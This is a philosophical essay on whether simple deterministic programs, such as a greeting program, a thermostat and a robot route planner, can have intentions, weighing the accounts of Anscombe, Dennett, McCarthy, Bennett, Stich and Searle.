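# Can a program intend anything? Simple deterministic code as the test case

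## Four small programs and the two meanings of "intention"

To intend something is to be set on doing it or bringing it about, as when a person intends to catch a train. Philosophers disagree about what this state consists in, and so about which things can have intentions. Adult humans certainly can, many animals probably can, and machines perhaps can. Short computer programs are a good test of the rival accounts because a reader can go through all the code and work out what it will do.

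The greeting program is about as short as a program can be:

```
print "I intend to greet you"
```

Every time the program runs, it prints "I intend to greet you". Read as English, the output asserts that whoever produced it has an intention. But the code contains only one instruction, to print those letters, and it would run just as well if they spelled "I intend to rob you". Hardly anyone would call the sentence true. The question is what, if anything, a programmer could add to make it true.

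### Three programs with more in them

The thermostat program reads a temperature and controls a heater.

```
heater = off
every minute:
    t = temperature reading
    if t < 19: heater = on
    if t > 21: heater = off
```

If the program receives readings of 20, 18, 20, 22 and 20 degrees in that order, the heater is off, on, on, off and off. The heater's state differs among the three readings of 20 because the program leaves it unchanged between the two thresholds. Its state at 20 degrees therefore depends on what happened before.

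The route planner moves a small robot across a room of 25 cells, with columns lettered A to E from west to east and rows numbered 1 to 5 from south to north. The planner starts with a map, the robot's position and a goal cell.

```
plan = shortest_route(map, position, goal)
while position is not goal and plan is not empty:
    next = first cell in plan
    if next holds an obstacle:
        mark the obstacle on map
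        plan = shortest_route(map, position, goal)
    else:
        move to next
        delete next from plan
```

Suppose the robot stands on A1 and the goal is D1. The program stores the plan B1, C1, D1 and moves the robot to B1. Someone has left a box on C1, so the program marks the box on its map, searches again, stores the longer plan B2, C2, D2, D1, and moves the robot along it to D1. If there were no other route, the search would return an empty plan and the program would stop. When several routes are equally short, the search chooses one by a fixed order of directions: east, west, north, south.

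The route table gets the robot across the same room with no search at all.

```
while position is not goal:
    try to move one cell in direction table[position, goal]
```

The table has 600 entries, one move for each pairing of the robot's 25 possible positions with the 24 other cells that could be its goal. To make it, a programmer runs the planner on the empty map for every pair and records the first move. One move per pair is enough because the planner breaks ties in a fixed order, so the rest of a route it chose at A1 is also the route it would choose if it planned again at B1. When the robot is sent from A1 to D1 across an empty room, the route table looks up "east" three times and makes the same moves as the planner. If there is a box on C1, the two programs behave differently. The table's entry for B1 is still "east", so the robot keeps pushing against the box until somebody switches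 it off.

| Program | Stores | Reads | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting program | one sentence | nothing | the screen |
| Thermostat program | two thresholds, the heater's last setting | the temperature | the heater |
| Route planner | a map, a goal, a plan | the robot's position, whether the next cell is free | the robot's position, the map, the plan |
| Route table | 600 moves, a goal | the robot's position | the robot's position |

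None of the four programs can rewrite its own instructions. The planner updates its plan and its map, but no line of its code changes its goal.

All four programs are deterministic, meaning that the code, starting state and inputs together determine the outputs. Sousek (2007), in *Intensional States and Computer Programs*, similarly defines a program as a list of instructions that determines a specific output for a specific input. The definition also needs the starting state, because the thermostat's heater can be on or off at the same 20 degrees. Following the philosopher John Searle, Sousek also separates a program from the computer that runs it. The thermostat's code controls a heater only when a machine runs it, and people who ask whether a program intends something usually mean the running program.

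### Intention, intentionality, intensionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, which is different from intention despite the similar name. Jeff Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives several examples: a name is about its bearer, a belief about the weather in South Bend is about South Bend, the lines on a map are about streets, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. The content of a state or sentence is what it is about, together with what it represents as true of that thing.

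The modern use of the word comes from Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that all mental phenomena have this directedness and that nothing physical does. He also found the relation puzzling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates the puzzle by comparing kissing with loving. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. The route planner at least imitates this. Given a map of a room that has since been demolished, it will still compute a route to a cell that no longer exists, though one might well think that the directedness here belongs to whoever drew the map.

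"Intensionality", with an s, is a feature of sentences. A place in a sentence is intensional if replacing the expression there with another that refers to the same thing can make a true sentence false. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name the same planet, so if Hesperus is shining, Phosphorus is too. But Ava may believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, if she thinks they are two planets. Reports of what people believe or intend often contain such places, so intensionality looked like a promising test for whether something has a mind.

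Intensionality is a poor test of intentionality. Suppose a cat sleeps on D1. If the robot moved to D1, it also moved to the cell where the cat sleeps. But if the planner was looking for D1, it sounds wrong to say that it was looking for the cell where the cat sleeps. This doesn't put the planner in the same class as Ava, because a compass passes the test too. It indicates the North Pole, but not where polar bears live, even if they live there. The test also fails in the other direction. As Speaks points out, "the thick blue line represents the St. Joseph River" plainly reports aboutness, but seems to contain no intensional context. The spellings get mixed up even in print. Sousek's essay uses "intensional states" throughout for what Searle's readers normally call intentional states.

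The two meanings are intending to do something and being about something, which is called intentionality. Intentions are only one kind of state with intentionality, alongside beliefs, wishes and fears. A woman who intends to catch the 8:15 must be in some state that is about the 8:15, or nothing would make that the train she intends to catch, rather than the 8:40. But something can be about a thing without intending anything, as a railway map is about the 8:15's route. If no state of any program is ever about anything, then the greeting program's sentence stays false whatever anyone adds to the code. If some states of programs are about things, we still have to determine which of them, if any, are intentions.

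G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the book from which most later work on the subject starts, illustrates that last point with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might match word for word, but if a list and the basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper corrects the contents of the basket (summarised in Thompson 1998, *Intention*). Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and intentions are like the shopper's.

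The route planner has something resembling both. When the robot meets the box on C1, the program corrects its map to match the room. The goal entry stays at D1, and the program keeps moving the robot until the robot's position matches the entry. The greeting program has no such division between its parts, because nothing that happens in the world could make any of them need correction. The planner shows that a short deterministic program can contain one item that plays the detective's part and another that plays the shopper's, though this doesn't prove that its goal entry is an intention.

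### Three uses of "intention"

Anscombe opens her book with three uses of "intention". A woman who intends to catch the 8:15 tomorrow, but has done nothing about it yet, has an intention for the future. If she runs down the street to catch it, catching it is the intention with which she acts. Her running is also an intentional action, which it would not be if a crowd were sweeping her along. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has three senses, as "bank" has two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the main task of the field as finding what unites the three uses. Most philosophers now start from the state of mind and use it to explain the action. Anscombe's followers resist this, and some hold that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it.

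The greeting program prints a sentence that states an intention for the future. Anscombe asks how an expression of intention differs from a mere prediction, and grammar does not settle the question. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, gives the example "I am going to fail this exam". A student who has failed every earlier exam may mean it as a prediction, which he would support with evidence. A student who wants to annoy his parents may mean it as an intention, which he would support by saying what makes failing attractive to him. The greeting program contains neither evidence nor anything that would make greeting attractive. Even if printing the words counts as a greeting, so that the program does what its output announces, that does not show an intention. A doormat with "Welcome" on it greets people in the same sense, and a prediction can come true without being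 an intention.

Anscombe proposes that an action is intentional if a certain question "Why?" applies to it, the one that asks for the agent's reason. Speaks contrasts this with two other questions that use the same word, one asking for evidence and one for a cause. The only answer to why the greeting program printed its sentence is a cause, namely that the instruction was there. The planner sent the robot north from B1 because the goal was D1 and a box stood on C1, which is a fuller answer and has the form of a reason. Much of the disagreement between accounts of intention is about whether this is the planner's reason or a cause that people find convenient to describe as one. Anscombe would also want the agent to know what it is doing without having to watch itself, as people usually know where their limbs are. The planner's stored plan lists the next move before the robot makes it, but it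 would take an argument to show that the list amounts to knowledge.

When "intention" is used for a further intention, the descriptions of an action fall into an order. In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which fills the water supply of a house, which poisons the people inside. Each later description can give the intention with which he does what the earlier ones describe. The planner's run looks similar, since the robot goes north in order to get round the box, and gets round the box in order to reach D1. The moment after the program has stored its first plan and before the robot has moved is even a counterpart to the case of the woman still in bed. At that moment the route table holds a goal and 600 moves, but no plan for this trip.

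### Functions, goals and borrowed aboutness

Each of the four programs has a function, because somebody wrote it for something, but having a function does not mean that a program itself pursues a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) illustrates the distinction with three machines. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it works the same way when fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different, because signals from the target correct its course. The paper calls such machines intrinsically purposeful and adds that purpose in this sense is compatible with determinism.

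By that standard the greeting program belongs with the clock. The thermostat program belongs with the torpedo, since the gap between the room's temperature and the set range controls the heater. The paper's method covers only inputs and outputs, not internal organisation, so it gives no reason to treat the planner and the route table differently on an empty map. "Intrinsic" here means only that reaching the goal is part of how the machine works. The machine need not have chosen the goal, since the torpedo did not choose its target and someone typed D1 into the planner.

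Having a function is not enough for aboutness either. A heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart is not about blood or anything else.

The last distinction, between derived and original intentionality, concerns where aboutness comes from. Ellis, in *Intentionality*, imagines a slab of rock whose natural markings happen to match the layout of a town. The slab represents nothing, because the match is a coincidence. Once somebody copies the markings and gives them to a friend as a guide to the town, the copy is a map. Its intentionality is derived because it exists only through people using the markings in a certain way. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has without getting it from the aboutness of something else. Many philosophers hold that thoughts have original intentionality and that words, maps and gauges do not. Others, including Daniel Dennett, reject any sharp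 line between the two kinds.

The greeting program's sentence is a clear case of derived aboutness, if there is such a thing, because it is about greeting as a result of how English speakers use its words. The planner is harder to classify. Its map is a block of 25 stored values that would work equally well for a room of the same shape in another town, but the program also uses those values to steer a robot around a real box, whether or not anyone is there to interpret them.

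### Four views of what is missing

Dennett holds that a thing has intentions if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it does. Searle holds that running a program is never enough for intentionality, because a program handles symbols by their form alone. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he thinks the meaning of symbols rests on the more basic intentionality of minds and brains. Michael Bratman treats an intention as a commitment that does a particular job in an agent's planning, so on his view a program with an intention would need a part that does this job. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan hold that an inner state gets its content from its history, either from what it came to indicate during learning or from what selection preserved it for doing.

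## The view that intending is being predictable as a rational agent

Of the four views, Daniel Dennett's makes it easiest for a program to have intentions. In *True Believers* (1981), he says that a true believer is any system whose behaviour an observer can "reliably and voluminously" predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett says little there about intentions as such, but his account also covers them, because reasoning from an agent's beliefs and desires often yields a decision about what to do, and the observer predicts that decision.

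### Three ways to predict a machine

A cook takes the physical stance when she predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner from what it is made of and how such matter behaves. Most people take the design stance toward an alarm clock. They don't know whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips, but they expect it to ring at the time on the dial because they assume it will do what its makers built it to do. This prediction can fail if the clock no longer works as designed, for example because someone has filled it with liquid helium.

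An observer who takes the intentional stance ignores even the design and decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. She works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. She predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

Under Dennett's rules, the observer assumes that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. A man who watched somebody load a gun can hardly claim that he didn't know it was loaded, but he may well not know how many people in the room wear glasses. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone who thinks there is a snake on the barstool is right that he seems to see one. The observer also ascribes desires for survival, food,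 comfort and the like, and for whatever the system believes to be a good means to these. She starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as the facts require.

The procedure works well on the route planner. In the earlier run from A1 to D1, there is a box on C1 that the map doesn't show. An observer who has never seen the code can reason that the planner has had no chance to learn about the box. So she ascribes to it the false belief that C1 is free, and correctly predicts that the robot will go east to B1, discover the box and go round it through row 2.

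She would predict less well if the goal were C3 and the room were empty, because six routes from A1 to C3 are equally short and rationality favours none of them. Someone who has read the code knows that the planner breaks ties by going east, so it will go east twice, then north twice. Dennett accepts this kind of limit. He says that in chess the stance seldom identifies the opponent's next move, but it can cut a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

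### The lectern and the greeting program

If successful prediction is enough for intending, the view seems to imply that everything has intentions. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, which is what the lectern does.

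Dennett answers that the stance gives us no new power to predict what the lectern will do. We already knew it would do nothing, and made up a belief and a desire to fit. In *Get Real* (1994), a reply to his critics, he explains that he included "voluminously" because a single successful prediction counts for very little. The stance is justified because an observer can produce as many predictions as she likes, on the spot, and find most of them far better than chance.

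The greeting program fails for the same reason as the lectern. An observer can say that it wants to greet people and believes that printing the sentence will do so, but she has to know about the sentence first. If she believes the sentence and uses it to predict what else the program will do, her predictions go wrong. Somebody who intended to greet a visitor would look for another way if the screen were off, and would probably not repeat the same words to the same visitor forty times. The program does nothing about the screen, and it prints the sentence every time someone runs it. A person's unforced word, which Dennett calls the very best evidence of what that person wants, is good evidence because people's words normally fit with much else that they do.

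### Martians and real patterns

Predictive power seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to think of it as wanting anything, and it would be odd if a thing were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. Robert Nozick pressed this point on Dennett with an example about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every human movement from the motions of particles, much as engineers predict a thermostat. Would people then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view?

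Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a pattern that is objectively there. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. They would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner on the phone, asking her husband whether he is bringing the boss to dinner and telling him to buy wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating everything that happens on the way, including how the car will brake at a junction five miles off. The human's success looks like magic to him. So an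 observer can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say more exactly what makes a pattern real. He prints several frames of 900 dots, each made from the same five black bars with a different amount of random noise. Transmitting a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise is slight, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. With enough noise, the list of exceptions grows so long that describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett concludes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description. He thinks beliefs are real in roughly the way centres of gravity are.

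The route table shows that more than one description can meet this criterion. Each of its 600 entries is one of four directions, so a plain listing takes 1,200 bits. A shorter description is that every entry is the first step of a shortest route to the goal, with a fixed order for ties. Because that order puts east and west first, the table also fits a simpler description, which is to go along the row to the goal's column and then along the column. Both descriptions capture a real pattern, but only the first makes the table sound like the work of something that looks for good routes. So to show that a system has beliefs, one must find a pattern in its behaviour and also show that a description in terms of beliefs and desires has an advantage over the alternatives.

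A later paper, *Really Real Patterns* (2022), objects that Dennett's account is unclear about its commitment to realism. It considers how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern, and argues that a short program can compute the interpretation when the pattern is genuine. The planner would presumably do well by that standard, since a few lines of code could read its goal and plan from memory.

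### How the thermostat could come to be about heat

Dennett says the stance works on thermostats. One can predict that a thermostat will turn the boiler off once it believes the room is warm enough. But he finds very little content in this belief. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. One can say at most that it takes something to be too high or too low and acts to correct it.

The thermostat program's states concern this room's temperature only because wires connect it to this room. If its input were connected to a float in a water tank and its output to the tank's inlet valve, the same code would keep the water between 19 and 21 centimetres deep. With other connections, it could regulate the speed of a train. Nothing in the code would reflect either change.

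Dennett then imagines giving the device an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that it can be told how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to find another job the device could do without being reorganised, until hardly any remain. Dennett thinks we can then say that the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats. He sees no "magic moment" at which this becomes true, and he places people at the far end of the same scale.

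The planner is a little further along the scale than the thermostat program. Its code would work just as well for a warehouse floor or a puzzle with 25 positions, but any substitute must have a five-by-five layout, four kinds of move and obstacles, whereas the thermostat program needs only a quantity that rises and falls. On Dennett's view, this gives the planner's states slightly more definite content. It also means that the question "Does the planner believe that C1 is free?" has no sharp yes-or-no answer.

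### McCarthy's rules for ascribing beliefs

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, held similar views, but wanted criteria for ascribing particular mental qualities to particular machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argues that ascribing a belief or an intention to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thinks such ascriptions to simple thermostats are legitimate but not very useful.

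The hard case for usefulness is a program whose complete listing we have, since in principle the listing determines everything the program will do. McCarthy gives six reasons for talking about its beliefs anyway:

1. The listing does not reveal the program's present state, and what we know about that state may be easiest to express as a belief or a goal.
2. A simulation may be far too slow, or we may not know enough about the surroundings to run one.
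3. We may be able to derive general statements that no finite number of simulations would give us.
4. Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of the code.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps in finding faults.
6. The difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

Most of these apply even to a planner this short. The listing doesn't show that the robot is heading for D1 today, or that the map has no box on it. There are 600 pairs of position and goal, and each of the other 23 cells can be free or blocked, which makes about five billion cases. One general statement covers them all: if the map is accurate and there is an open route to the goal, the robot takes a shortest one. McCarthy's example of fault-finding is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If it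 refuses to run a user's program, a technician might guess that it believes the user has used up his quota or doesn't want to run anything. The technician can often test such guesses while knowing little about the system's inner workings.

McCarthy points out that all six reasons come from limits on what we can know and calculate. But he argues that beliefs are more than a convenience for people who can't follow the code, because even inhabitants who knew everything relevant about their world would still need to ascribe them. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell is on or off and a fixed rule determines its next state from its neighbours. Patterns of cells can form computers, and McCarthy imagines robots built this way that know both the rule and the exact state in which their world began. They still cannot calculate the future in time, because if a general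 method for predicting the grid ahead of events existed, someone could build a robot that used it to predict its own next move and then did something else. McCarthy claims that a robot that has to compete or cooperate with others will therefore need to treat them as having beliefs and purposes, though he admits that he has no idea how to prove this last step.

The argument shows that ascribing beliefs can be indispensable in a fully deterministic world. It doesn't show that the ascriptions are literally true, which depends largely on what "the same information" means. If Ava thinks that C1 is free, she will walk that way, say it is free when asked, and perhaps put a chair there. The planner will only plan routes through C1. McCarthy won't discuss the objection that a machine has no beliefs unless it also does some further thing. He wants to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, because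 the machines of his day have small minds that differ a good deal from each other.

McCarthy's own thermostat works just like the thermostat program. He ascribes to it exactly three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no belief about whether the heat is on, whereas Dennett playfully allows his thermostat beliefs about whether the boiler is on. McCarthy's smaller list seems right for the thermostat program, which sets the heater but never checks it.

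The smaller list follows from his general method, which gives criteria for judging a whole set of ascriptions rather than a direct definition of belief. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, include obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as information comes in, and make the machine's behaviour look reasonable given its goals. Among ascriptions that explain the behaviour equally well, he prefers the most economical. By this standard, the best account of a stone contains no beliefs, because a stone does nothing and never changes.

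Two of McCarthy's criteria conflict when applied to the greeting program. When a machine produces sentences that we can read as assertions, McCarthy wants to count them among its beliefs, unless we suppose that it has some reason to lie. By that criterion alone, the greeting program would believe that it intends to greet somebody. But this belief would explain nothing that the print instruction doesn't already explain, and McCarthy would like a machine's statements to further goals that we have some reason to ascribe to it. Economy is therefore the stronger consideration, and it puts the greeting program in the same class as the stones.

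### Would editing the sentence change the intention?

McCarthy also proposes a test for deliberate action: an output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. At first sight, the greeting program passes. If a programmer changes the string to "I intend to rob you", the output changes too. If the string is the program's intention, then the output depends on that intention, as the test requires.

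The flaw is in the counterfactual. McCarthy says that a claim about what would have happened makes sense only within a simplified theory that divides the system into separate components, so that we can change one and leave the others alone. In his example, two ski instructors disagree about why a pupil fell. They can settle whether bent knees would have saved him because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate things. A theory that treats the string as an intention has to offer a similar advantage, and this one doesn't, because the string is just what the program prints. Changing it to "Grass is green" alters the output just as much, although nobody would call that string an intention. Changing it to "I intend to rob you" doesn't make anything else about the program more like a robber.

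If the programmer changes the planner's goal from D1 to A5, the robot sets off in another direction, goes round different boxes and stops in a different corner. Given the unchanged map and starting position, that one edit explains all of these differences, which is a good reason to treat the goal as a separate component. Even the thermostat program has something similar. If its thresholds were 15 and 17, a reading of 18 would no longer turn the heater on. The route table also has a goal that can be changed separately, since its goal entry determines which of the 600 moves it looks up, but no edit to that entry will get the robot round a box.

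Passing this test shows at most that the goal entry plays the part of an intention in a useful theory. McCarthy suggests treating intention itself by writing axioms for a predicate *intends*, which relates an actor, an action and a state. Under one axiom, a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He is tempted to use this as a definition but decides against it. He also mentions a stronger proposal by the philosopher David Armstrong, which requires a commitment to do the thing one way or another, as a self-correcting mechanism does. McCarthy is content for several versions of intention to coexist.

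The two conditions give different results for the planner. We can fairly ascribe to it the belief that it will move to B1, because B1 is at the head of its stored plan. But it is hard to find anything in the program that amounts to a belief that it could do otherwise, since the search considers other routes but keeps no record of them once it finishes. By McCarthy's own rule of economy, we should hesitate to add that belief. The planner fits Armstrong's condition much better, since it finds another route when a box blocks the first one, while the route table keeps pushing. The axiom states only a sufficient condition, so the planner could fail to meet it and still intend to reach D1.

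### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers himself an ally of Dennett's but thinks Dennett is wrong about the thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he accepts that beliefs and desires can explain behaviour in a purely physical creature. But he thinks we are entitled to use them only when they group together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common, a rule he calls the unity condition.

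A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, and saying that the creature wants food and thinks there is some nearby adds nothing. Another animal might find food sometimes by smell and sometimes by sound, and get it by running, swimming, climbing or killing. These cases have no single stimulus or movement in common, but each time the animal could do something to get food, and it did. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning getting food, so we are entitled to say that the animal wants it.

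The thermostat resembles the sea creature. A single mechanism links low readings to heating and high readings to no heating, and once we know about it, attributing a belief to the thermostat explains nothing more. Bennett agrees that the thermostat has the bare skeleton of a mind, because it does one thing in order to bring about another, but this is not enough for it to have a mind. An ordinary vending machine lacks even the skeleton, since it does nothing to get coins into itself. Like Dennett, Bennett regards having a mind as a matter of degree, though he adds that some things can fall below the bottom of the scale.

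Dennett seems to half agree with Bennett on this point. Bennett quotes him as saying that if a much too simple mechanical explanation turns out to be correct, it does count against the more elaborate one in terms of beliefs. Bennett complains that Dennett never makes this an official condition. If he did, he would have to give up the claim that a thermostat has beliefs, though he could keep nearly everything else.

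The route table fails the unity condition because the rule about columns and rows covers everything it does without mentioning an attempt to get somewhere. The planner is a more difficult case. When a box blocks the way east, the robot sometimes goes north, sometimes south and sometimes back west. No pairing of a kind of obstacle with a kind of movement covers this behaviour, but each move belongs to a route to the goal, and that unites them. However, one short search procedure produces all the moves, and Bennett says that an explanation that relies on a single mechanism does not involve intentionality. But mechanisms are harder to count in a program than in a thermostat, and one could call an entire brain a single mechanism too. If we go by kinds of stimulus and kinds of movement, as Bennett does in his examples, the planner meets the condition, though only for crossing rooms.

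### Stich on mistakes and puppets

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, reprinted in his collected papers, Stephen Stich (2011) attacks the assumption that the agent is rational. He describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change. An observer who assumed perfect rationality would have to conclude that the boy is cheating or thinks quarters are worth 23 cents. The natural first thought is that he isn't very good at sums yet. Stich argues that we can describe such mistakes in ordinary talk about beliefs, but that a perfectly rational agent could not make them, so we could not describe them if "belief" meant what Dennett's theory says it means.

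Suppose, similarly, that a bug makes the planner's search ignore row 5, and one day the only open route to the goal runs through that row. The robot stays where it is, although a strictly rational agent with the same goal and the same accurate map would move. We would naturally say that the planner wants to get to D1 and has failed to see the way.

Stich finds two responses in Dennett's writings. The strict one is that the intentional stance fails when rationality does, and the observer must go back to the design stance. This is good advice for the buggy planner, since somebody can open the code and find the fault, but it is much less plausible for the boy, whose design nobody knows and whose mistake nobody finds puzzling. The milder response is to allow for agents with known gaps in memory or reasoning. Stich prefers it, but thinks it makes the ideal of rationality unnecessary. He thinks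 we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, and we make sense of the boy because we get sums wrong too.

Dennett has moved towards the milder response without giving up the ideal. In *True Believers* he says that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. In *Get Real* he calls talk of beliefs a huge idealisation of a messy psychology, and warns that anyone who insists on necessary and sufficient conditions will find no believers among ordinary people. He compares asking who counts as a believer to asking how badly an FM tuner can work before it stops being one. This is a fair answer to Stich's examples, but it makes rationality a poor guide to who has a mind, because within its 25 cells the planner comes closer to the ideal than the boy does. The boy is so far ahead only because we can predict more things, and more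 kinds of things, about him.

Stich's other objection is that Dennett's standard ignores what produces the behaviour. In a 1980 reply to Stich, Dennett had admitted that some startling discoveries could upset our view of who is a believer, for instance if certain "people" turned out to be organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich asks why they should, since the puppets' behaviour would be as predictable as ever and Dennett's standard should still count them as believers. If we would nevertheless stop calling them believers, what produces the behaviour must matter as well.

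A passage in *Get Real* suggests how Dennett might reply. He compares Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up stored answers, to a navigator who finds his position from printed tables. The navigator isn't being mindless, because somebody did the hard calculations in advance. If a machine gives intelligent answers from a table, Dennett says, an intelligent agent was at work somewhere, though we may be unable to tell who by looking at the machine. The puppets' cleverness would then belong to the Martians, and the route table's good moves to the planner that computed them. One could also credit the planner's moves to the programmer who wrote the search. But Dennett can't use that step to separate programs from people, because he holds that evolution designed people too.

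## The view that programs have only borrowed meaning

John Searle holds that no amount of successful prediction could show that a program intends anything. He thinks intention depends on what goes on inside, and a running program contains only symbols that the machine handles by their shape. Any meaning they have comes from the people who write the program or read its output. On this view, the greeting program's sentence is about greeting in the same way as a line in a phrasebook, and adding more code would not change that.

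### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program can answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though that isn't in the story, because the program stores a general description of what happens in restaurants.

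Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with a stack of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for which Chinese shapes to hand out in response to which others. The people outside call one batch of shapes "a story", another batch "questions", and the shapes he hands back "answers". In time he gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand the story, so he doesn't know that there is a hamburger in it. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories.

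Searle later turned this into a short argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives in roughly these steps:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, so their states mean something.
3. Syntax is not by itself enough for content.
4. So a program is not by itself enough for a mind.

The Chinese room supports the third step. The man has everything a program could give him, yet he understands no Chinese. Someone could run the greeting program the same way, copying out the Chinese for "I intend to greet you" whenever a bell rings, without intending to greet anybody.

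Searle regards brains as machines that think, and he leaves open whether Martians made of different stuff could think too. He denies only that running a program could ever be what makes a machine think. According to the abstract of *Minds, brains, and programs*, anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. Searle means this to be trivial, since equal powers are just whatever powers are enough to produce intentionality, but he can't say which ones those are. He compares them to the chemistry behind photosynthesis and leaves the details to science.

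### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle adds a third case to original and derived intentionality. A person's thirst has original intentionality, which Searle calls intrinsic. The French words "j'ai soif", which mean "I am thirsty", have derived intentionality. When people say that a lawn is thirsty, they are speaking metaphorically, since the lawn has no intentionality and only behaves in some ways as if it wanted water. Searle calls this kind of metaphor "as-if intentionality".

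A program can involve both lesser cases. The greeting program's sentence and the planner's map have derived intentionality. But if somebody says that the planner wants to get to D1, Searle would treat the remark like the one about the lawn. He thinks we talk this way about automatic doors and thermostats because tools are extensions of our own purposes.

Searle replies to McCarthy's thermostat example that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He says the study of the mind starts from such facts, and a theory that denies them is false. He admits that he is asserting this without argument. He then says that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and that a piece of metal on the wall is not a candidate for any of these. He also objects that if McCarthy were right, minds would be everywhere, and strong AI could no longer explain what distinguishes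 a mind from a liver.

This last complaint is unfair to McCarthy. In the sentence Searle quotes, McCarthy ascribes beliefs to most machines "capable of problem solving performance", and it is Searle who extends this to the telephone and the light switch. Under McCarthy's own rules, stones have no beliefs. The list of nervous and superstitious beliefs is a stronger point, because it shows how much of human belief is missing from the thermostat's three possible "beliefs". Dennett would agree, but he would call this a difference of degree. Searle thinks the machine lacks understanding entirely, and says that he understands German imperfectly, whereas a computer's understanding of a story is zero.

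### What an intention is, on Searle's account

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle says that beliefs, desires and intentions have conditions of satisfaction, which are whatever must be the case for the belief to be true or for the desire or intention to be fulfilled. If Ava wants to be on D1 and somebody carries her there, her desire is fulfilled. But if she intends to walk to D1 and somebody carries her, her intention isn't fulfilled. The intention itself has to cause the walking, and Searle makes this part of its content, so Ava intends to walk to D1 as a result of this very intention.

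The intention also has to cause the action in the right way. Searle discusses a man who intends to kill his uncle and is so agitated by the thought that he drives badly and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The intention caused the death, but the man didn't kill his uncle intentionally. Searle therefore separates the prior intention, which a person forms before acting, from the intention in action, which is present during the act and directs the movement. The nephew had a prior intention, but he had no intention in action to kill anyone when he hit the pedestrian. Someone who gets up and paces while thinking has only an intention in action. Searle finds an intention in action without the movement in a patient described by William James. The patient has no feeling in his arm, and he tries to raise it with his eyes shut while somebody holds it down. When he opens his eyes,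 he is surprised to find that it hasn't moved.

The greeting program has neither kind of intention. It has no prior intention because, before it prints, none of its states represents a future greeting. When it prints, nothing in it resembles the patient's attempt, which occurred even though the arm stayed down. If the screen is off, the instruction runs as usual, and only people who wanted the greeting would count its absence as a failure.

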